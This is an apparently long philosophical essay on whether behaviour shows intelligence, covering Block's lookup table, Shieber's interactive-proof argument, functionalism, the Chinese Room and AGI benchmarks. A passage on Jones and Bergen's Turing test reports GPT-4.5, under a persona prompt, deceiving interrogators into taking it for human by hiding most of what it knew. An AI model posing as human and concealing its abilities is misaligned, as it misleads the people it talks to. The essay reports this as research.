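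Block's argument gives critics of language models less support than one might expect, because a model that works differently from a brain may still be intelligent, like Block's Martians.

### Is the machine a fair counterexample?

Block credits the lookup-table machine's intelligence to its programmers, but he doesn't say the same of every machine. If engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems, its solutions are its own, just as our intelligence is ours although our parents had a good deal to do with it. When the lookup-table machine makes a pun, however, the programmers can point to the colleague who thought of it. In a footnote, Block adds that a table with the same contents would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmer. His objection is ultimately that the machine's processing is of the most elementary sort, whatever the table's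 origin.

Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligence", since we ordinarily judge people's intelligence by what they say and do. Block replies with a story that the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true. A man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, playing black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's move in his game against the second, then copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on. Once we know this, we stop thinking that Jones is a genius, and we don't feel that we have changed the meaning of "genius". Block concludes that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances.

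That seems right, but Jones only relays moves between his opponents, so a game against just one of them would expose him. His case shows that some behaviour can mislead, which no sensible behaviourist denies. To show that even a complete set of behavioural capacities can mislead, Block needs a machine that gives sensible replies in every case, and it is fair to ask whether such a machine is possible.

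Block starts from an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. For an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences, the machine would need to store (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He says the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument to work. Logical possibility is enough to refute a behavioural definition of intelligence, but not the weaker claim that Copeland attributes to Turing, which concerns only the actual world.

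The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources required. Block answers that this definition concedes psychologism, because it sets a condition on the system's internal processing. He also thinks the condition is hard to state properly. If a method only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some variant of his machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not, since for all we know our own methods only postpone it.

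Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that its processes are the reason. As far as psychology is concerned, he says, "there may be chaos inside". He thinks the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, and that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism.

One fault in the machine as Block first describes it is that it can't discuss this morning's news unless the programmers have kept its list up to date. Block replies that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years may still be intelligent. He also extends the example beyond typing. An intelligent being could have eyes that deliver only a finite number of pictures, each made of dots, so a robot could in principle look up its movements as well as its words. If such a robot did what a sensible person would do in every situation, Ben-Yami would have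 no behaviour to criticise, so his objection works only if some failure would remain however good the table was.

### What would the table have to contain?

The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought people had accepted Block's verdict without thinking hard enough about the table. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) works out what it would have to contain. If the judge may type up to 500 characters per turn, there are about 10⁹⁸⁸ possible inputs each time. Most are gibberish, so he limits the judge mainly to a list of 10,000 common words, which still leaves about 10³⁶⁷. For fifty exchanges, he puts the size of the tree of possible conversations at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. (Multiplying his own figures gives 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but the difference hardly matters here.) The table must also specify how fast to type each reply, because the person it imitates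 would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

McDermott does not allow the table any shortcuts. Suppose the judge says his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine what it is. A programmer would be tempted to store the name and insert it into one general reply, rather than write separate branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio. But then the program would no longer be a pure table, and with each such shortcut the programmer would be doing a little more ordinary AI research. Block had suggested that a few small trees and a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's might be enough to match ordinary human conversation. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how to do this, and that anyone who thinks it possible should produce the program.

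McDermott's more surprising claim is that the table itself might be intelligent. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and counts as intelligent. A compiler, a program that rewrites other programs, could then optimise the model for a one-hour conversation. It would work out the model's response to every possible first remark, then every possible second remark, and so on, replacing each calculation with a stored answer. After an unimaginable number of steps, the result would be equivalent to Block's table. No step would change the program's behaviour, and McDermott can find no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent.

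This argument doesn't quite work. A man can go bald even though no single hair makes the difference, so the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the table and the model are alike. The compiler also has to carry out the model's calculations to find out in advance what the model would say. If those calculations amount to thinking, the thinking happens while the compiler is running, and the finished table only records it. McDermott refuses to count a table that a team of actors has filled in by imagining all Aunt Bertha's conversations, because it would only pass on the actors' thoughts after a delay. The same objection seems to apply to the compiler's table. His analysis is a good reason to be wary of quick intuitions about something so large, but not much of a reason to think the table is intelligent.

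### Twenty ten-digit numbers

Even if Block is right about his machine, an examiner can still ask whether a real device could be such a machine. Levesque answers this question for a task much simpler than conversation in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He was arguing against Searle's claim about following rules without understanding, but his example applies equally well to Block.

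In one thought experiment, a person who cannot add sits in a room and receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers. He has a very large book, Book A, with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. He uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and the rest to reach the answer, which he copies out. He always gives the right sum, but he isn't adding. The list fits easily on one page, but each number has 10¹⁰ possible values, counting those that begin with zeros, so the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

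Book B is only a pamphlet, with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest. Levesque says that a person who learns Book B by heart has learned to add, even if nobody tells him it is called addition.

Levesque also considers a stranger book that might work, which uses a device to look up the sum of any two ten-digit numbers and goes through the list one number at a time. He counts this as addition too, in base ten billion instead of base ten. In general, he argues, anyone who can't look up the whole answer has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and any method of doing so for arbitrary lists deserves to be called addition, however bizarre. We already count the method that Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962 as multiplication,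 though it multiplies long numbers in far fewer steps than the one we learn at school. Levesque is therefore as liberal about different ways of adding as Block is about different ways of thinking.

An examiner can now learn something about a device without opening it. Suppose the device contains a table that covers only a fraction f of the possible lists, and the device gets all the others wrong. If she picks n lists at random, the device will answer them all correctly with probability fⁿ.

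| Share of possible lists in the table | Chance of getting twenty random lists right |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 50 per cent | About 1 in a million |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 10²⁰ |

A device that passes can therefore very likely add up well over half of all possible lists. It can't be looking up the answers in a table, because a table covering even one per cent of the lists would need 10¹⁹⁸ entries. Levesque thought that 10²⁰ entries were about the most that anyone could store with the technology of 2009. A table of that size would include a random list with probability 10⁻¹⁸⁰, so a single correct answer would practically rule it out. A blind guess would be right less than once in ten billion attempts, so the device must be computing the sums.

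The examiner has to choose the lists at random after the builders have finished the device. She must also make sure that nobody is sending it answers, because a device that gets answers from outside doesn't need a large table. The only thing she needs to know about its internals is a rough upper limit on their storage, which she can get from the device's size.

### The Turing test as a statistical proof

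The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) applies similar reasoning to conversation in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. He grants that Block's machine is conceivable, so passing the test doesn't logically entail intelligence. But to converse, the machine needs a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber argues that an examiner can detect this internal fault from behaviour alone if she accepts a tiny chance of error.

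His model is the interactive proof, a technique from computer science. Suppose a man claims that two complicated networks of dots and lines are different, and not the same network drawn in two ways. A sceptic who can't tell secretly picks one, redraws it with the dots rearranged, and asks him which it was. If the networks are different, a man with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The sceptic never gets a deductive proof, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by repeating the test.

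In the same way, an examiner can test a system on a random sample of all possible conversations. Shieber suggests that a system has a general capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and he sets the pass mark at three-quarters of the sample. A system without that capacity has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of passing with a sample of 100, and about 1 in 10²⁷ with a sample of 1,000. Both thresholds can be changed, as long as the pass mark stays higher than the proportion that defines the capacity.

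The size of the table limits how long the conversation can last, because each extra bit of information in the interrogator's remarks doubles the number of conversations that the table has to cover. Shieber generously assumes that the whole universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is roughly 2⁶⁷⁰. English text carries only about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to predict from those before them. A table as large as the universe would therefore run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. If the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would run out after about four minutes. In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounted for communication time and lowered the limit to a few seconds.

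Block suggested that his machine might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, any region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter is divided.

The one-minute figure depends on the interrogator. Someone who says hello and asks about the weather uses far fewer bits than Shieber's average, and a modest table could include the most common openings. Shieber points out that, for a related reason, a good conversation is evidence only for the person who chose the questions. Someone who reads the transcript can't tell whether the interrogator kept to subjects the developers had prepared, as often happens in a product demonstration.

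None of this refutes Block's claim about the nature of intelligence. If physics allowed larger tables, one could hold an hour-long conversation and be no more intelligent than a smaller one. Shieber accepts that something about the internals matters, and says that other arguments might still show that passing the test is not enough for intelligence. But he denies that the possibility of Block's machine gives an examiner any practical reason to distrust a long and varied test.

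### What a small system could still get away with

A language model with a trillion weights, stored at sixteen bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. By Shieber's method, a lookup table of this size could cover questions of up to about 44 characters, or roughly nine words. If used for arithmetic instead, it would have just about enough room for the sums of all pairs of six-digit numbers. A model of this size that replies sensibly to long and unpredictable questions is therefore not Block's machine. It may still have memorised a great deal, since two terabytes can hold hundreds of billions of words. The argument from size rules out memorisation as an explanation of good answers to unpredictable questions, but not to familiar ones.

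The argument also applies only to tables, in which every input needs its own entry. A rule can cover any number of inputs. The reply with a space for the judge's name works for every judge, and ELIZA needed only two hundred lines to have some reply to every possible sentence, though it could not stay sensible for long. A system of modest size might therefore contain millions of narrow rules, each good for one kind of remark, and have no general ability.

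Levesque can safely dismiss this possibility for addition, because a random list of numbers has no pattern for a narrow rule to exploit and only one answer is right. But conversation may be easier to fake than addition even if it is much more complex, so he is wrong to infer from its complexity that it must be harder. What people say is full of patterns, and many different replies to the same remark are sensible. "Why do you think so?", for example, is a sensible reply to a great many remarks.

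McDermott was confident that no collection of tricks would get through an hour's conversation, and he seems to have been right about the chatbots of 2013, which relied on handwritten rules. But training on vast amounts of text could produce far more rules than any team could write.

Levesque's account of Book B suggests how an examiner might detect a system that relies on a collection of narrow rules. Strictly speaking, someone who has learned the instructions in Book B can add only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. We say simply that he can add, because one more page of instructions would let him add lists of any length. A system that relies on narrow rules would need a new rule for each new kind of question. The examiner should therefore ask kinds of question for which the system has had no chance to acquire a rule. To identify them, she will usually need to know something about its training.

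## Does functionalism say that mechanism does not matter?

People who think intelligence depends on how a system gets its answers are reluctant to call a giant table or a heap of narrow rules intelligent. Functionalists are reputed not to share this concern. In Tech Policy Press, Eryk Salvaggio replies to the Nature article by tracing the case for intelligent machines to functionalism, which he takes to assume that "if a machine behaves consistently as if it were intelligent, it is intelligent". He describes a language model as a system that engineers designed to deceive functionalists.

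The view he describes is behaviourism. Functionalists ignore what a mind is made of, but they define each mental state partly by its relations to other internal states, so they are committed to claims about how a system is organised inside. They would have to say that a system with all the right outputs but the wrong organisation only appears to have a mind.

Salvaggio has some excuse, because people use "functionalism" in several ways. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on how to interpret what AI systems can do, calls most current systems "functionalists" because they match the output of natural minds by different mechanisms, much as an aeroplane flies without working like a bird. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on consciousness, more helpfully uses "shallow functionalism" for views on which only the relation of inputs to outputs matters. It reserves "functionalism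 proper" for the thesis, introduced by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1967, that mental states depend on deeper functions.

### A machine that sells drinks

Functionalism lets the definition of each mental state mention other mental states, both as causes and as effects. Block introduces it in *Troubles with Functionalism* through an objection to behaviourism. A behaviourist might say that to want a drink is to be disposed to put coins in a drinks machine, but a thirsty person who doesn't know what the machine sells will walk past it. What she does depends on her beliefs as well as her desire, so no list of inputs and outputs can define the desire on its own.

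His example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and has two internal states, S1 and S2.

| Coin | If the machine is in S1 | If the machine is in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to S2 | Gives a Coke, goes to S1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to S1 |

The table specifies S2 only by what the machine does in that state and where it goes next. It doesn't mention credit, although we would naturally say that in S2 the customer has a nickel in credit. Anything that fits these relations counts as S2, whether it is a lever, a charge or a drop of water. Block says that thinking of S1 as wanting a dime and S2 as wanting a nickel gives a crude picture of functionalism. No functionalist believes that a drinks machine wants anything, but the simplest version of the theory defines people's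 mental states in the same way, with a vastly larger table.

Suppose an engineer builds a second machine, which serves customers for ten coins and then shuts down. It holds a list of every possible series of up to ten coins, with the right thing to dispense after each. A pointer moves to a new entry whenever a coin drops. With two kinds of coin, the list needs 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries. Over those ten coins, no customer could tell the two machines apart. But the first machine keeps returning to S1, while the second never returns to any position it has been in. The first has one state for a nickel in credit, whereas the second has hundreds of positions, each with its own entries to follow. These differences give a functionalist grounds for describing the two machines differently during those ten coins, which a behaviourist lacks.

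Mathematically, the second machine also fits the first table if we sort its positions into two groups and call them S1 and S2. To distinguish the two machines, functionalists therefore need a stricter definition of an internal state, on which a state must act as a single cause and can't be just a label for a scattered collection of positions. It is hard to say how strict the definition should be, and the answer matters a good deal for neural networks, where nobody has labelled the states in advance.

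### Task, procedure and material

The table does not specify what S1 and S2 consist of, so machines made of very different materials can have the same states. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Putnam and others used it to argue against the view that mental states are identical to brain states, because if a belief is a functional state, a creature without a brain could have it.

Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* describes two versions of an AND gate, a computer component that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. In the electrical version, two closed switches complete a circuit, and a magnet then closes a third switch. In the other, a leashed cat watches two caged mice, and if both come into view, it strains hard enough to lift the gate of a third mouse's cage. The two versions are computationally equivalent, because only the relation of inputs to outputs counts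 for such simple components. Block adds that these are the only computational devices for which behaviourism is true. Two multipliers that accept and return decimal numbers, for example, can always give the same answers without being computationally equivalent. If one converts the numbers to binary, multiplies and converts back, while the other works in decimal throughout, they run different programs.

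The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for such a device. The first is the task it performs, which for a multiplier means producing 63 from 7 and 9. The second is its procedure, such as starting from zero and adding 7 nine times. The third is the material that carries out the procedure. Behaviourists care only about the task. Functionalists care about the task and the procedure, and someone who identifies mental states with brain states cares about the material.

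Chen and his co-authors' claim that intelligence can be realised in different substrates is about Marr's third level. If true, it answers the objection that silicon can't think, but it gives no reason to believe that every procedure with the right results is intelligent. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) includes the necessary condition when it states the functionalist idea: cognition can emerge from many structurally distinct systems "if they are arranged appropriately".

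### How much has to match?

Functionalists disagree about what counts as an appropriate arrangement. Some take the defining roles of mental states from common-sense ideas, such as the idea that people generally act to get what they want in light of what they believe. Others, whom Block calls psychofunctionalists, leave psychologists to discover the roles through scientific research.

The common-sense version of functionalism can require very little of a mechanism. Block gives a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. If we define pain by its place in this theory, a machine can have it with only artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states in the right order. A richer theory would exclude this machine, but if it includes every detail of human psychology, it will also exclude Block's Martians,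 who behave as we do but think by different mechanisms. Block calls including too much "liberalism" and excluding too much "chauvinism", and he argues that no version of functionalism avoids both.

Functionalists split in the same way over language agents, which are programs that use a language model to write down observations, goals and plans in English and then act on them. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), common-sense functionalism implies more or less directly that such agents have beliefs and desires, because their builders designed the English records to play the roles that common sense gives to beliefs and desires. A psychofunctionalist may deny that they have either, because their inner workings are so unlike ours. The two functionalists could agree about everything an agent does and everything that happens inside it and still disagree about whether it believes anything, so more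 inspection wouldn't settle their dispute.

### Where mechanism matters least

Some philosophers come close to saying that mechanism doesn't matter. Daniel Dennett proposed that we understand minds by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as a rational agent and predicting its behaviour from what it ought to believe and want. One of his examples is a chess program that "thinks" it should get its queen out early. The program has no such rule, and the early queen is a side effect of many other rules. Block replies that a belief in the scientific sense has to be something inside the player that affects what she does. A human player might also bring her queen out early because of her habits. If someone pointed this out, she might say that she had better change them, which we would hardly expect if she believed in bringing the queen out early.

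Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places Dennett in a tradition that includes W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. Davidson asked how one could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and asked how to "solve for the rest". Chalmers reports that philosophers have gradually moved from Davidson's version of the question towards Lewis's. The lookup-table machine is one reason to make that move. Block says that Davidson and many others who reject behaviourism still think there can be no mental difference without a difference in behaviour. They would have to credit the table with the beliefs of the person it imitates. Dennett, at least, avoids that result by ruling out methods that lead to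 an exponential explosion.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever interpret chatbots in this spirit. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis" that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe, desire and wonder. They argue that people make sense of chatbots by attributing a whole set of attitudes to them at once. People do this, and it helps them predict what a chatbot will say. But the same method would work equally well on the lookup-table machine, so a functionalist will want further reason to think that chatbots have these attitudes.

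A dispositional account of belief identifies a belief with a pattern of dispositions. To believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is to be disposed to say so, to go to Paris to see it, and to be surprised by a photograph of it in Rome. In a story by Dennett that shows the appeal of this account, a surgeon inserts the sentence "I have a sister in Cleveland" into a patient's brain. When asked whether she has a sister, the patient says yes, in Cleveland, but then she can't give the sister's name or age, remembers that she is an only child, and wonders why she said it. An internal record isn't a belief if the rest of the pattern is missing. Chalmers describes a later, similar experiment in which researchers altered a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called",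 it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

Someone who holds a dispositional account can therefore say that a system's internals explain the pattern of dispositions but do not constitute the belief. If only outward dispositions count, the lookup-table machine has beliefs for as long as its list lasts. If the pattern also includes dispositions to draw conclusions silently or to feel surprise, the machine lacks those dispositions, but the account is then partly about what goes on inside.

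Computer scientists often prefer a working definition of intelligence as the capacity to reach goals in many environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made it exact:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum runs over all computable environments with limited total reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chess computer earns a reward of 1 in an environment of 20 bits and nothing elsewhere. Its score is 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth. A crude learner that earns 0.1 in a single environment of 3 bits scores 0.1 ÷ 8 = 0.0125, about 13,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue,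 the program that beat the world chess champion, below a simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

Legg and Hutter deliberately put no limits on the agent's internals. Their formula gives the same score to any two agents that always act alike, so a large enough table of stored actions could score almost as well as the agent it copied. That is a serious fault if the formula is meant to describe what intelligence is, but much less serious for an engineer comparing what systems can achieve. Legg and Hutter also point out that nobody could run the formula as a test, because its complexity term, K, is not computable and an examiner could try only a finite sample of environments.

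### Searle's Chinese Room

Block's lookup-table machine behaves correctly but runs the wrong program. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running even the right program is not enough for understanding. Suppose that scientists have written down the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with this program, translated into English instructions and bound in a library of books. Someone passes him a slip of paper with Chinese characters. A board on the wall shows the number 17, so he takes down book 17, looks up the characters, and follows the instructions for changing the marks on his scratch pad, writing a reply and putting the next number on the board. Chinese speakers outside find his replies sensible, but he does not understand them.

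The man is following a table like the drinks machine's, and the number on the board serves as his internal state. A behaviourist and a functionalist should both say there is understanding here, so the argument is a problem for functionalism in a way that Block's machine isn't.

The best-known answer is the systems reply, which says that the man may understand no Chinese although the whole system of man, books, pad and board does. Similarly, Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never has. Searle replied that the man could memorise the books and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system and still understand nothing. Block answers by imagining the work as a nine-to-five job. While the man is on duty, a Chinese speaker who talks to him might learn of a plan to become a magician. At five o'clock the man goes home without having heard of the plan,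 which is on hold until he returns to work. On this view two intelligent systems share one body, so it's no surprise that one is unaware of the other's thoughts.

The systems reply shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from the man's failure to understand, but it doesn't show that the system understands. Block thinks whether it does depends on whether the theory of thought as symbol processing is true, which he regards as an empirical question. To show how it could be true, he describes a small adding device with two gates. One gate writes a 1 if its two input symbols differ and a 0 if they are the same. The other writes a 1 only if both are 1. Given 1 and 1, they write 10, which is two in binary. The gates respond only to the shapes of symbols, but the device adds numbers because its engineer arranged the gates so that the output symbols stand for the sum of the numbers the input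 symbols stand for. This also begins to answer Feser's argument about form and meaning. Searle objected that such matches are easy to find, and that one could read computations into the states of a wall. Block replies that the match has to hold for every input the device might have received, and a wall fails that condition.

Block also separates intelligence from the ability to think about particular things. If particles in a swamp came together by chance into an exact copy of your brain, it could solve arithmetic problems once someone connected it up. It could not think about the Pantheon, because it had never had any causal contact with the Pantheon. He concludes that intelligence depends on what a system can do, while thinking about something depends partly on the system's history. If he is right, Searle's room could be intelligent even if it understands no Chinese, as Searle claims. Others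 deny that history matters here. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) identifies a system's grasp of a subject with the finite structure that generates its correct answers, and treats the training that produced the structure as a separate matter.

Searle's argument is also awkward for people who want to inspect language models. If even the right program isn't enough for understanding, researchers could trace every computation in a model and their findings would never count as evidence that it understands.

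### What could overturn a verdict?

Functionalists can accept behaviour as evidence, and usually have to, since it is most of what we have about other people. But the behaviour is evidence of an organisation inside the system, and a functionalist who learned that the organisation was missing would have to withdraw the verdict. In the drinks machine example, a customer who had seen only coins and drinks might reasonably guess that the second machine kept track of credit, but would drop the guess on seeing the list. Block says that anyone who wanted to discover the program of an alien computer would be a fool not to open it and look at the circuits.

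Functionalism also limits which discoveries count against the verdict that a model is intelligent. Finding that it answered from a stored list would be a reason to withdraw the verdict, but finding that it runs on silicon or multiplies by a method no school teaches would not. For language models, the evidence about inner workings may well support the verdict. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers have now found such a variety of mechanisms, from superficial statistics to much more sophisticated ones, that it is "increasingly untenable" to think of the models as approximations to Block's machine.

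Palminteri and Wu, in *Beyond Computational Functionalism*, complain that functionalism requires too much knowledge of mechanism, which is nearly the opposite of Salvaggio's complaint. They are writing about consciousness, but their argument also applies to intelligence. The difficulty, which resembles Maudlin's, is that nobody yet knows which computations to look for. They propose to attribute a mental property whenever it helps to explain and predict a system's behaviour, and to revise the attribution as evidence comes in. They accept that a match in computations could be sufficient, but deny that it is necessary. A functionalist can follow their advice in practice, provided that the later evidence may include what researchers find inside the system.

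Nobody could carry out Lewis's task for Karl, because nobody could know all the facts about his brain, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system, including its weights, activations and training history. Chalmers wants them to build a "thought logger", which would turn these facts into a running list of what the system believes and wants. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement at 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. This is hard because nobody has a complete theory of which computational facts make it true that a system believes something. Most current theories are based on what a state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. Chalmers thinks that partial theories are achievable and that AI systems will be a good place to test them, but he expects the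 work to take decades.

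## Which behavioural tests of general intelligence exist, and how have AI systems scored?

Until someone builds a tool that records an AI system's thoughts, most claims about the intelligence of AI systems will rest on behavioural tests. Researchers have based these tests on four ideas of intelligence: passing for human, having the full range of human abilities, earning rewards in as many environments as possible, and learning quickly in unfamiliar ones. A system could do very well by one of these standards and badly by another.

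### Passing for a person

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-player version of Turing's game with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 online workers. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games. A machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator took it for the person, so random guessing would give a win rate of 50 per cent.

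| Machine | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38 per cent |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 per cent |
| ELIZA | 23 per cent |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 per cent |

The persona was a set of written instructions telling the model to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, rarely writes more than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Without the persona, the model still received background information, such as the rules of the game and recent news, but the only guidance on how to behave was to convince the interrogator that it was human. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying enough attention to recognise an obvious machine.

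Even GPT-4.5 without the persona met Turing's own figure. He had predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, and against this version they were right 64 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen set a stricter standard, that interrogators do no better than chance, and the models without the persona failed it among the undergraduates. In an earlier study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator talked to a single partner, and took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time but real humans only 67 per cent of the time. An interrogator who suspects everybody would lower both figures. The side-by-side result is easier to interpret because one of the two partners must be human, so general suspicion makes no difference.

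Critics have long objected that the game measures a talent for deception and the gullibility of the interrogators. The records of the games partly support them. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a player was human. Jones and Bergen reply that a machine may lose through a superficial slip but can't win by tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the person it is up against. This reply assumes that interrogators look for signs of intelligence. An interrogator who looks for slang and missing full stops may well prefer a machine that copies them to a person who writes carefully. With the same weights, GPT-4.5 won twice as often when it was instructed to hide most of what it knew.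 Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the game directly tests humanlikeness, not intelligence.

### The range of human abilities

General intelligence can also be assessed by how many things a system does well, whether or not it seems human. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called "levels of AGI", which rates performance and generality separately, so a chess program can rank very high on performance without being general. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems do at least as well as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, respectively, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues chose to rate capabilities rather than processes, so a system's level doesn't show whether it thinks as people do. They rated the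 ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI and thought that no general system had yet reached the competent level.

The scale has no fixed set of tests. A system might beat 99 per cent of skilled adults at six tasks and only 20 per cent at four others, and whether it counts as competent in general would depend on who chose the tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, says it is still unclear how to tell how far AI systems are from matching human cognitive abilities, and proposes a framework for testing those abilities one by one.

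*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It lists ten broad abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores tend to rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, the two tests probably draw on the same ability. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent means AGI.

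| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tasks resemble those that psychologists give to people. One is to say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, and another is to retell a story some time after hearing it. Hendrycks and colleagues specified the tasks but did not publish a fixed set of questions. They left graders to use the best tests available, so two graders could reach different totals. Their project page still gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the figure of 57 per cent describes a model from August 2025 rather than today's best systems.

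A single total can also mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn. A system could score 90 per cent and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. The total depends much more on how the ten scores are combined than on how they are weighted. GPT-5 would get 51 per cent if long-term memory storage counted double and 63 per cent if it didn't count at all, but both models would get zero if the scores were multiplied. Hendrycks and colleagues add the scores, which lets strong parts make up for weak ones, even though they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power.

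One of the authors is Gary Marcus, who complained that the Nature article had replaced flexible competence with benchmark scores. He evidently accepts a behavioural standard with a pass mark, although this one is much broader than the benchmarks he criticised.

The battery is behavioural, but it is meant to reveal something about the underlying abilities. The paper proposing it warns of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. A model that can't store new memories may be able to reread an enormous transcript before each reply, and one that recalls facts unreliably may search the web. In people, a good memory score is evidence of a good memory because we know how human scores on different tests correlate, but we can't assume that machine scores correlate in the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism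 that, although the theory of human abilities is fixed, those who adapt it to machines still have to decide how to weight the domains and what memory aids to allow. The definition also doesn't state whether performance in response to prompts is enough, which seems a serious omission given that the prompt doubled a model's win rate in the imitation game.

### Every computable environment

Human abilities are a natural standard for human-level intelligence but too narrow a standard for intelligence in general. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, discussed above under functionalism, instead adds up an agent's expected rewards in all computable environments. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves that environment's weight. *Universal Intelligence* explains that the idea grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns as well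 as possible across all these environments.

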